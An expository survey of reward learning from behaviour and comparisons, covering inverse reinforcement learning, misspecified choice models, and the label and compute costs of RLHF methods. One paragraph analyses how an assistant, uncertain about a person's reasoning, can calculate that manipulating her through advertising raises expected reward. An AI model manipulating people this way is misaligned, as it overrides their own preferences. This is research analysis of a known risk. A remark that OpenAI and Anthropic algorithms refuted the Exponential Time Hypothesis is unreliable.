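Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the planner that always follows $\pi$, since it runs about as fast as $\pi$. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three useless pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest.

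### Assumptions and other evidence

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Even a weak assumption can rule out a lot. If the assistant assumes that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, it can reject the idea that Ana is a perfect minimiser, but not the idea that she wants to do exactly what she does, including missing the ferry.

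The learner can also use what psychologists know about common biases. For example, Owain Evans and colleagues infer short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting together with a person's preferences. The learner then only has to estimate how strong a known bias is, but it will misinterpret behavior caused by any bias it leaves out.

Another approach is to learn the planner from data. The assistant could watch Ana play a game in which it knows how she scores points, and assume she makes the same kinds of mistakes on holiday. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tested methods that learn the planner and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

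If Ana tells the assistant that she wants to catch the ferry, her statement is evidence only if the assistant assumes some connection between what she says and what she wants. Speaking is also behaviour, and a suitable planner can explain any statement under any reward. Suppose the assistant assumes that she describes her wishes correctly 90% of the time, and it initially thought she was equally likely to want to catch the ferry or not. After hearing her, it can be 90% sure that she does. This assumption about her accuracy is often reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

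A learner could also examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Her cards almost certainly beat his, but he has been betting as if he had a very strong hand. She stays in the game. She may be trying to win money, relying on the odds, or trying to flatter Bob by losing to him, relying on his confidence. Both motives lead to the same action through different calculations. If Alice were a computer program, someone who knew what each variable stood for could identify her motive by reading her code. It is much harder to work out what each part of a human brain represents.

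Uncertainty about the planner can even give an assistant a reason to manipulate someone. Suppose Ana's usual holiday is worth 10 to her. With enough advertising, the assistant could get her to spend it in an amusement arcade, which is worth 9.95 by her original tastes. The assistant is 99% sure that the advertising would merely mislead her, but it assigns a 1% probability to her reward having always valued the arcade at 20 once she has seen the advertising. The expected value of advertising is $0.99 \times 9.95 + 0.01 \times 20 = 10.05$, so the assistant advertises. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant that can choose what to make people want will often find something easy enough to provide that the manipulation is worthwhile.

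### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. Someone new to a film service may watch many genres before discovering that they like thrillers, and a learner that treats all their choices as equally informative will misread the early ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches such a person. The person sees the reward after each action, but the observer sees only the action.

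The first assumption is that the person is a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. Suppose Ana tries three restaurants a few times each and then always goes to the Greek one. The observer can infer that the Greek restaurant is the best, or nearly the best, but not how much better it is or which of the others is second best.

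The proof uses an even simpler case, in which Ana goes to the Greek restaurant every night. She has no regret if all three restaurants are equally good, or if the Greek one is worth 1 and the others 0. Any estimate of the rewards must be far off in at least one of these two situations, and watching for longer doesn't help. This is a worst case, and an observer who knew how Ana decides when to try something new might learn more.

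Knowing the best action is enough to act well in the same situation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always copies Ana's previous choice loses at most 1 more in total than she does. If she loses 5 over 100 dinners through early experiments, the observer loses at most 6. When the best action depends on the state, copying her last choice in each state adds at most 1 per state. But if the Greek restaurant closes, the observer won't know where to send her instead.

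An observer can learn more from a person who keeps making Boltzmann errors. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that at time $t$ the person chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \hat R_t(a))$, where the estimate $\hat R_t$ gets closer to the true reward over time. Let $p_t(a)$ be the share of past choices that went to action $a$. Up to an added constant, the observer's estimate is

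$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log p_t(a).$$

If Ana has chosen the three restaurants 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the estimate puts the first ahead of the second by 0.51 and ahead of the third by 0.92. The observer has to know $\beta$ to get the sizes of these gaps right.

The shares include Ana's early mistakes, but these matter less as the data grow. If the total error in her own estimates grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, the observer's average error shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so it is 20 times as large if Ana visits her least-visited restaurant 1% of the time as it is if she visits it 20% of the time.

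Accurate rewards lead to good decisions, so this bound also limits the observer's losses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method has a better guarantee, one that doesn't get worse when some actions are rare.

The Boltzmann assumption is demanding because it implies that Ana keeps choosing worse restaurants at a fixed rate even after she has learned exactly how good each one is. If she stops making mistakes as she learns, the observer is back in the no-regret case and can count on learning only which restaurant is her favourite.

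### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate work this out for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data.

A learner that wrongly assumes the Boltzmann model can often still find out which policies are optimal. The person has to take every action sometimes and the best ones most often, but the other probabilities can be anything. Suppose Ana's true values are 10 for the coast, 6 for the mountains and 0 for the city, and that she chooses them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann errors will find that the coast is best but wrongly conclude that the mountains and the city are equally good.

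To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about $\beta$. Under the maximum-entropy model, it can be wrong only about how much the person likes variety if the whole ranking has to be right. The model in which people always act optimally tolerates no errors, except in trivial environments.

None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount rate or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they are opposites). An error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the learned reward about 0.5 from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated.

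The cause is potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only at one particular discount rate. Suppose Ana gets a reward of 1 for each day she spends at the coast and has a discount rate of 0.9, but the assistant assumes 0.91. At 0.91, her behaviour also fits a reward with a potential of −200 at the coast:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in the mountains | 0 |
| Go to the coast | −181 |
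| Stay at the coast | 19 |
| Leave the coast | 200 |

At a discount rate of 0.91, moving from the mountains to the coast and staying there is worth $-181 + 0.91 \times 19/0.09 \approx 11$, which is better than staying in the mountains. At 0.9, it is worth $-181 + 0.9 \times 19/0.1 = -10$. If the assistant learns this reward and then plans with Ana's actual discount rate, it will keep her in the mountains.

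This result is less alarming for two reasons. First, if the assistant also used 0.91 for planning, it would send Ana to the coast. Under the Boltzmann model, the actions that seem best are always the ones she takes most often, so the errors cancel as long as the assistant uses the same wrong discount rate throughout and stays in the environment where it watched her. Second, the advice changes only if the reward is extreme. With an error of 0.01 in the discount rate, the potential at the coast must be below −100, and with an error of 0.001 it must be below −1,000. A learner that excludes such extreme rewards would avoid the problem in this example.

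Errors in the transition probabilities do similar damage. If the assistant is wrong about how often the mystery tour goes to the lake, it can learn rewards for the lake and the castle that fit Ana's bookings but make no sense given the true probabilities.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. If Ana's reward is 0.01 higher for the coast than for the mountains and $\beta = 1$, she chooses the coast 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if the difference is reversed. Distinguishing these two cases with a 5% risk of error takes about 108,000 choices. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof depends on rewards close to zero, which seem unlikely in practice. But someone with $\beta = 0.01$ and a reward difference of 1 would behave the same way, so behaviour that looks indifferent may also come from a person who cares a lot and chooses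 badly.

The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. If Ana doesn't know that a helicopter flies to the island, an assistant that thinks she does may conclude that she dislikes helicopters. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that such errors are sometimes catastrophic. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced these errors.

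An imperfect model can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes people prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Such a system can do well without separating drivers' preferences from their habits, as long as the roads it covers are much like those in its data.

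### Biased feedback in rare situations

Sometimes people judge well in most situations and badly in a few. In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) asks how much feedback a learner needs when people judge badly in only a fraction $\alpha$ of situations.

Suppose travellers compare pairs of answers from the assistant, and 1% of their questions are about visas ($\alpha = 0.01$). For visa questions, either the longer answer is always better or the shorter one always is, and the assistant has to find out which. Travellers pick the better answer to these questions with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$, which is 60% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For all other questions, length doesn't matter, and travellers are equally likely to pick either answer.

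Gaikwad proves that after $n$ questions, the expected loss in at least one of the two cases is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the loss from getting visa questions wrong, averaged over all questions, not a discount rate. The bound shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows, although Gaikwad calls this an impossibility result. The number of questions needed is of order $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ times the logarithm of the desired reduction in loss, rather than exponential. In the example, the bound requires at least 1,130 questions to reduce the loss to a tenth of $\gamma$.

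Gaikwad also gives a method that achieves this order of growth if the assistant has a flag that identifies visa questions. The assistant goes through incoming questions, asks for a comparison only when the flag appears, and follows the majority. For a tenfold reduction, it needs

$$\frac{\ln 10}{2\varepsilon^2} \approx 115$$

comparisons. Because only one question in 100 is about visas, it has to go through about 11,500 questions to find them. This is much less work than it sounds, since nobody has to judge the other 11,400. The number of comparisons doesn't depend on $\alpha$ at all.

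Without a perfect flag, the cost rises steeply:

| Flag | Questions examined | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 11,500 | 115 |
| Finds half the visa questions and wrongly flags 5% of the others | 251,000 | 13,700 |
| None | 1.15 million | 1.15 million |

The last two rows apply the same majority rule to every comparison collected, including the many that dilute the evidence because they are not about visas. These make up most of the comparisons. Gaikwad's formula for an imperfect flag gives a minimum of only 23,000 questions for the second row because it counts just the comparisons about visas, which the assistant cannot identify.

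These figures assume that travellers are right more often than wrong. Gaikwad describes a worse situation, in which people favour the better answer with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ in one case and $1/2 - \varepsilon$ in the other. If there are only two possible answers, both cases produce identical data. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 60% of travellers choose the longer answer when it is better, and 60% still choose it when the shorter answer is better, because only 40% then choose correctly. No number of comparisons can distinguish the cases, for the same reason that no amount of behaviour can distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser. Gaikwad's proofs don't cover this situation, because they assume that the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons in one case and 40% in the other. The assistant needs evidence from elsewhere to tell which case it is in, and a single visa question with a reliably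 correct answer would be enough.

A learner without such evidence can at least prepare for the worst case. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, assume that the probability of each answer winning a comparison may be wrong by up to $\rho$, and train the model against the worst error within that limit. This adds to the usual training loss a penalty that grows with $\rho$ and with how far training has shifted the model's preference between the two answers.

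The penalty moves the observed share of votes for a single pair of answers towards 50% by up to $\rho$, if we ignore how training affects which answers people compare. With $\rho = 0.15$, the model treats an 80% majority as 65% and a 60% majority as a tie. It therefore learns no preference about the length of visa answers. This protects it from the travellers' bias but doesn't show which length is better. The model also learns less from the questions that travellers judge well, because the penalty applies to every comparison.

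## Training language models on comparisons: how many labels and how much computing

Developers train language models on votes much like the travellers' choices between visa answers. The method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), usually has four steps:

1. Developers start with a *base model* that can already write sensible responses. It gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.
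2. The model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a person labels the better one.
3. A program fits a reward function $r(x,y)$ to these labels.
4. Further training changes the model so that its responses earn more reward, with a penalty for moving far from the base model.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ as

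$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The program looks for the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) points out that this problem is concave if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels is NP-hard, but the Bradley–Terry fit avoids that problem because it measures errors smoothly instead of counting contradictions.

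The fourth step looks for the policy with the highest

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model.) The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

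Suppose the base model writes an excellent itinerary for Ana once in 1,000 attempts, and the itinerary's reward is 5 higher than that of every other response. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes it 13% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.5$, 96% of the time.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) merges the last two steps. It uses this formula to express rewards in terms of the model's probabilities, so the program can train the model on the labels without a separate reward function.

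In *offline* RLHF, developers collect all the labels before training. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the results depend on how well this fixed data covers good responses. In *online* RLHF, the partly trained model writes new responses for people to compare, developers train it further on their comparisons, and the cycle repeats.

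### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can learn from comparisons with little overhead. This is true even though comparisons contain less information than rewards, since anyone who knows two rewards can work out which is higher.

The method estimates rewards from comparisons and passes them to the algorithm. It keeps every candidate reward function that fits the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a trip to the lake, and the candidates all give roughly the same value, the method uses that value without asking Ana. Otherwise, Ana compares the lake trip with a fixed reference trip many times. If she picks the lake 73% of the time, its reward must be 1 higher than the reference trip's.

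The algorithm needs no more trajectories than it would with the true rewards. The number of comparisons is of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\,g(\varepsilon)^2}.$$

For a linear reward, $d$ is roughly the number of features. The algorithm can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best even if the rewards are off by $g(\varepsilon)$. The quantity $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that links reward gaps to choices. The number of comparisons doesn't depend on how many trajectories the algorithm uses.

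The method fails if the learner doesn't know the shape of this curve. Suppose Ana picks the coast over the mountains 73% of the time, the mountains over the city 62% of the time, and the coast over the city 82% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she values the coast 1 more than the mountains, and the mountains 0.5 more than the city. But a different curve fits the same percentages with gaps of 1 and 0.9. Now an airline offers a fare that takes her to the coast with probability 40% and otherwise to the city. If the city is worth 0, the fare is worth 0.6 and the mountains 0.5 under Bradley–Terry, so Ana should take the fare. Under the other curve, the fare is worth 0.76 and the mountains 0.9, so she should choose the mountains. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be undetermined even when only two curves are possible. It can also be undetermined if people always pick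 the better option, because their choices then reveal only how they rank the options.

Choosing the best response to a prompt requires only the order of the responses. The fourth step of RLHF also requires the sizes of the gaps between their rewards, because it weighs reward against the penalty for changing the model.

Wang and colleagues also cover circular preferences, which no reward function can represent. They look for a *von Neumann winner*, a randomised policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. If Ana's preferences among the coast, the mountains and the city are circular, choosing each a third of the time meets this condition. The learner can find such a policy by treating the problem as a game between two players.

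A method that needs few comparisons can still require too much computing. Wu and Sun report that earlier methods with guaranteed low regret were intractable even in environments with few states. They give the first such method that runs in polynomial time. It adds random noise to its reward estimates so it sometimes tries options that look slightly worse, and it collects a comparison only when randomly drawn reward functions differ in how they rate the pair.

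Over $T$ rounds, this method can achieve regret of order $T^{1-c}$ with order $T^{2c}$ comparisons, for any $c$ between 0 and 1/2. No method can improve on this trade-off. For a million rounds, ignoring other factors, 1,000 comparisons give a regret of about 32,000, and a million comparisons give a regret of 1,000.

### Why a wide range of rewards can require more labels

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows:

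| Largest reward gap | How often the worse response wins | $1/\alpha^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% of the time | 26 |
| 2 | 12% of the time | 91 |
| 5 | Once in 149 comparisons | 23,000 |
| 10 | Once in 22,000 comparisons | 490 million |

The last column is the factor by which the slope multiplies Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of comparisons. Wu and Sun's bound contains a similar factor.

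Suppose the base model's itinerary has a reward of 0, and two better ones have rewards of 10 and 12. Both almost always beat the base model's itinerary. In 10,000 comparisons with it, the one with reward 10 has a 64% chance of never losing, and the one with reward 12 has a 94% chance, so these labels give little evidence about which of the two is better. If people compare the two directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and a majority of five votes picks it 99% of the time.

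*Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this idea. All earlier bounds for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model grew exponentially with the reward range $R_{\max}$, and other researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. Large gaps in reward are common in practice, for example when a question has only one correct answer.

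The SE-POPO method works in about $R_{\max}$ stages. In each stage, the model in training writes one response in each pair and a fixed opponent writes the other. The first opponent is the base model, and the model trained in each stage becomes the opponent for the next. Training uses the DPO loss plus a bonus for policies that might beat the opponent more often.

If the opponent is poor, the best response $y^*$ beats it almost every time. Suppose training reaches a win rate within 10 percentage points of that, or about 90%. For a single pair of responses, that means a reward about 2.2 higher than the opponent's. Each stage therefore gains a roughly constant amount until the opponent is good. After that, win rates become a reliable guide to reward. For a response $y$ whose reward is at most 1 higher than that of the opponent's response $y'$, Chen and colleagues prove that

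$$r(x,y^*) - r(x,y) \le 20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^* \succ y' \mid x) - P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

SE-POPO needs a number of labels of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7 \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The main proof assumes that one of these is correct and that choice probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. This is the first bound that grows polynomially with the reward range, but it is not always smaller than an exponential one. For $R_{\max} = 10$, the factor $R_{\max}^7$ is ten million, while $e^{R_{\max}}$ is only 22,000. The polynomial becomes the smaller of the two at a range of about 21.5.

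Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of SE-POPO on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, with labels from another model. After three rounds, it won 73.3% of comparisons on new prompts of the same kind, against 72.4% for ordinary online DPO. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, it scored 40.1, against 36.1 for online DPO. Its responses were slightly longer, which they attribute to the simplified bonus.

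A separate test supports their explanation of why the opponent matters. They trained one model on pairs of responses it wrote itself and another on pairs in which the base model wrote one response. After two rounds, both beat the base model 87% of the time, but their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes other work that also avoids the exponential factor by optimising win rates instead of rewards.

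### Which pairs to label

Developers can also get more from each label by choosing better pairs. In *best-of-N* sampling, the base model writes $N$ responses and someone picks the best. The training pair is the best response and another from the same batch, often a random one. With $N = 2$, this is an ordinary comparison.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger $N$ increases the gaps in the learned reward. Let $F(x,y)$ be the share of the base model's responses that are no better than $y$. If the rejected response comes from an independent draw and every individual response is rare, their formulas give

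$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') \approx (N-1)\ln\frac{F(x,y)}{F(x,y')}.$$

Suppose one itinerary is at least as good as 90% of the base model's itineraries and another is at least as good as 45%. The learned gap between them is about 0.7 for $N = 2$ and 10.4 for $N = 16$. A larger gap makes the order easier to learn, because small estimation errors are less likely to reverse it. But the size of the gap depends on $N$ and the base model, so it doesn't measure how much better people think one itinerary is than the other.

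A larger $N$ also narrows the range of comparisons. The chosen response comes from the worse half of the base model's output with probability 1/4 for $N = 2$, but only 1/65,536 for $N = 16$. The data then contain little information about which of two poor responses is better. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with *connectivity*, which is high if the training pairs cover the differences that matter in later use. Connectivity can fall exponentially with $N$, and their bound on the error from limited data is proportional to $1/(N^2 \times \text{connectivity})$.

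The best $N$ therefore depends on the number of labels. In an experiment with responses from a Llama model, 2,048 labels with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels with $N = 2$. In a simulation with 131,072 labels, $N = 2$ was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N = 8$.

The larger $N$ saves human effort only if people can pick the best of 16 responses much faster than by comparing them two at a time. They might manage this with pictures. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 labels would take 30,720, almost four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary ones. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that finding the best response takes at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, or four for $N = 16$, but that is the number of rounds in the tournament, not the number of comparisons.

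Developers can also change which responses the base model supplies. Two kinds of response are easier to separate when many others fall between them in quality. In a test on safety data, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it.

### When few labels still require a lot of computing

A response of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take $10^{80}$ forms, so no learner can check them all. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study the computing this requires and measure it by the number of responses the learner draws from a language model. The learner discovers a response and its features $\phi(x,y)$ only when a model produces it. In their weak setting, it can draw only from the base model. In their strong setting, it can also draw from any *linear softmax policy*,

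$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

for any weights $\theta$ it chooses from an allowed set. This is similar to training only the last layer of a language model. If the true reward is linear in the features, the best policy $\pi^*$ is one of these policies. For simplicity, each label is a numerical score, but Foster and colleagues note that their algorithms extend to comparisons.

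The *coverage coefficient* measures how much more often the best policy gives a response than the base model does:

$$C = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the best policy writes Ana's ideal itinerary half the time and the base model writes it once in 2,000 attempts, $C$ is at least 1,000. A high $C$ means poor coverage, but $C$ cannot exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the base model.

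Poor coverage need not increase the number of labels. A method called XPO needs only order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ of them, whatever the coverage. For ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But Foster and colleagues prove that any method must draw at least about

$$\min\{C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

responses, unless it labels at least an eighth as many responses as could possibly exist. The exact theorem is somewhat weaker. For $R_{\max} = 1$, the exponential is $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, and the number of features has to be at least $1/\beta^3$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and 8,000 features, the bound is about 22,000 draws if coverage is that poor.

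The proof uses a case with one good response, which the base model almost never writes. The policies $\pi_\theta$ almost never write it either, unless $\theta$ is close to the true weights. To find it, the learner can search for such a $\theta$, which takes a number of tries exponential in $d$, or draw about $C$ responses from the base model.

The table compares three methods, without constants and logarithms:

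| Method | Labels | Responses drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, which doesn't explore deliberately | At least $\min\{C, e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$ | As many as labels |
| XPO, which adds a bonus for exploration | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | No polynomial bound known |
| SpannerSampling | $\dfrac{R_{\max}^2 d^2}{\beta \min\{\varepsilon, \beta\}}$ | $C\,\dfrac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2} \times (\text{labels})^2$ |

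Foster and colleagues designed SpannerSampling to need few labels and, when coverage is good, little computing. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model but collects labels only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier labelled pairs don't cover. If it already has labels for several pairs of itineraries that differ in warmth, it skips further such pairs and collects labels for the first pair that differs in quietness. The number of labels in this phase depends on the number of features and the accuracy required, so the program can draw as many responses as it needs without more labels.

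Next, the program fits a reward to the labels and uses that reward to filter new responses from the base model. It keeps each response with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's estimated reward relative to that of another response drawn from the base model. If the labels so far give too little information about how the two responses differ, the program sets $r$ to zero. Without this rule, an overestimated reward could make the program discard far more than $C$ responses for each one it keeps. It then asks for labels on the responses it kept and fits the reward again.

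An amount of computing that grows only polynomially can still be large. For ten features, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = \varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 10,000 labels and $C \times 10^{10}$ draws. After training, the system still has to draw up to about $C$ responses from the base model for each one it gives.

Changing only how the model is trained does not solve this problem. Foster and colleagues show that a method cannot keep the number of labels polynomial in $d$ and $1/\beta$ and its running time polynomial in $d$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ if it asks for labels only on responses drawn from policies of the form $\pi_\theta$, as online DPO and XPO do. SpannerSampling achieves both by filtering responses.

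The proof reduces a logic problem called Max-$k$-DNF to choosing $\theta$. Each response represents a clause that is true only if $k$ conditions all hold, and $\theta$ represents an assignment of true and false to the variables. Unless the assignment satisfies many clauses, $\pi_\theta$ almost always gives an empty response that reveals nothing about the reward. To get a useful response, the learner has to find such an assignment, which is the hard part of Max-$k$-DNF.

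This hardness result assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that even algorithms using random numbers need exponential time for 3-SAT. The randomised hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so the 3-SAT algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that refuted the ordinary hypothesis refute both. Foster and colleagues' proof that the randomised hypothesis implies the hardness result is still valid, but it no longer rules out an efficient training method. The lower bound on draws still holds because it needs no such assumption.

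Building a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can reduce the computation needed. If the best policy is twice as likely as the base model to choose each of 30 tokens, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole response is $2^{30}$, or about a billion. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose computation depends on the ratio per token, which is 2 in this example. It requires the best policy to have a linear softmax form at every token, so the features of an unfinished response must already indicate how well it can turn out.

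### Why simple methods often do well

Many developers use *greedy* methods, which fit a reward, train the model on it and collect the next labels on the new model's responses. These methods have no bonus for exploration, but they still explore because of the penalty in the training objective, which has weight $\beta$. If rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, every response keeps at least $e^{-2B/\beta}$ of its original probability. For $B = 1$, this is 14% with $\beta = 1$ and two billionths with $\beta = 0.1$.

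*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a regret bound for such a method and notes that exploration bonuses usually take much more computing. The bound depends on a measure of how complex the possible rewards are. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) replaces this measure with a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Both bounds contain the factor $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$, which is about 7 for $\beta = 1$ and about five billion for $\beta = 0.1$. They therefore guarantee efficiency only when the penalty is large enough compared with the rewards, which is consistent with the lower bound for online DPO.

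Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, offers another explanation. The usual measure of regret requires the learner to get the probability of every response right, but many applications need only the best response. Order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ offline comparisons are enough to find it, instead of order $1/\varepsilon$, so reducing the error tenfold takes a fixed number of extra labels instead of ten times as many. In online learning, the total regret stays below a constant however long training lasts.

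These results require that, under every candidate reward function, the best response to each prompt beats all others by some minimum amount. When the estimated rewards are accurate to within half that amount, the response with the highest estimate is the best one. The chance of a less accurate estimate falls exponentially with the number of labels. Near-ties violate this condition, but choosing the wrong response in a near-tie loses little reward.

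For pairs of responses, the constant in the online bound grows like $e^{8B/\beta}$, which is about 3,000 when $B = \beta = 1$ and 26 billion when $B = 1$ and $\beta = 1/3$. Learning was much faster than the bound suggests in Kang's simulation with six possible responses, where regret fell almost to zero within 100 rounds for values of $\beta$ from 1/3 to 1. Kang had selected a test problem in which the best response was always at least 0.27 better than the next best.

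### Finding good responses when the reward is known

If Ana could give the assistant her exact reward function, it would no longer need labels. The difficulties with wide reward ranges and badly chosen pairs would disappear, because they are limits on learning what people want. But the assistant would still have to find a response with a high reward.

Foster and colleagues' lower bound involves both problems. In the strong setting, a learner that knew the true weights could immediately draw from the best policy, so the difficulty is discovering those weights without having seen the good response. In the weak setting, even a learner that knew the weights would have to draw about $C$ responses from the base model before the good one appeared.

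Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study this search in a model where each prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens, with $k$ choices for each token. A response earns 1 if it is completely correct and 0 otherwise. If the base model writes the correct response with probability $\alpha$, training can raise this to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

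reward checks, where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. For $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this comes to 12,000 checks, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the base model only guesses at random, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$. With ten choices for each of 20 tokens, the number of checks then exceeds $10^{20}$.

The prompts the base model handles worst therefore limit how far training can reduce the average error. Suppose the model writes the correct response at least 1% of the time for 95% of prompts and guesses at random for the other 5%. Reducing the error to slightly above 5% takes a manageable number of checks, but going well below that can take order $k^N$ checks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this using only the base model and rewards for complete responses. Better pre-training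 doesn't help unless it uses enough labelled examples to achieve the lower error by itself.

They call this barrier computational because it remains even when a learned reward function does all the checking, so no further human labels are needed. They also compared the language model Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 math problems. Training had raised the chance of a correct answer on many problems, but neither version solved any of the hardest ones.

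Rewards for unfinished responses can remove the barrier. If the learner can check after each token whether the response is still correct, it can find the tokens one at a time. The number of checks then grows like $Nk$ instead of $k^N$. In the example, that is 200 checks instead of $10^{20}$.

But these checks have to be accurate. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers a system that can extend any unfinished response and score it with an approximate reward model. In the worst case, the time needed to find good responses still grows exponentially with their length unless the reward model has a small *Bellman error*. This means, roughly, that its score for an unfinished response matches the average of its scores after one more token.

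## Many people and many objectives

Developers collect labels from many people, who may want different things. Developers also want a model to meet several objectives at once, such as being helpful, honest and harmless. Some researchers treat this as a problem of reaching agreement and study how much people and AI systems must communicate before they all give nearly the same estimates.

### How two people come to agree

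The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who reason perfectly by Bayes' rule cannot "agree to disagree" if they have a *common prior*, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must be equal.

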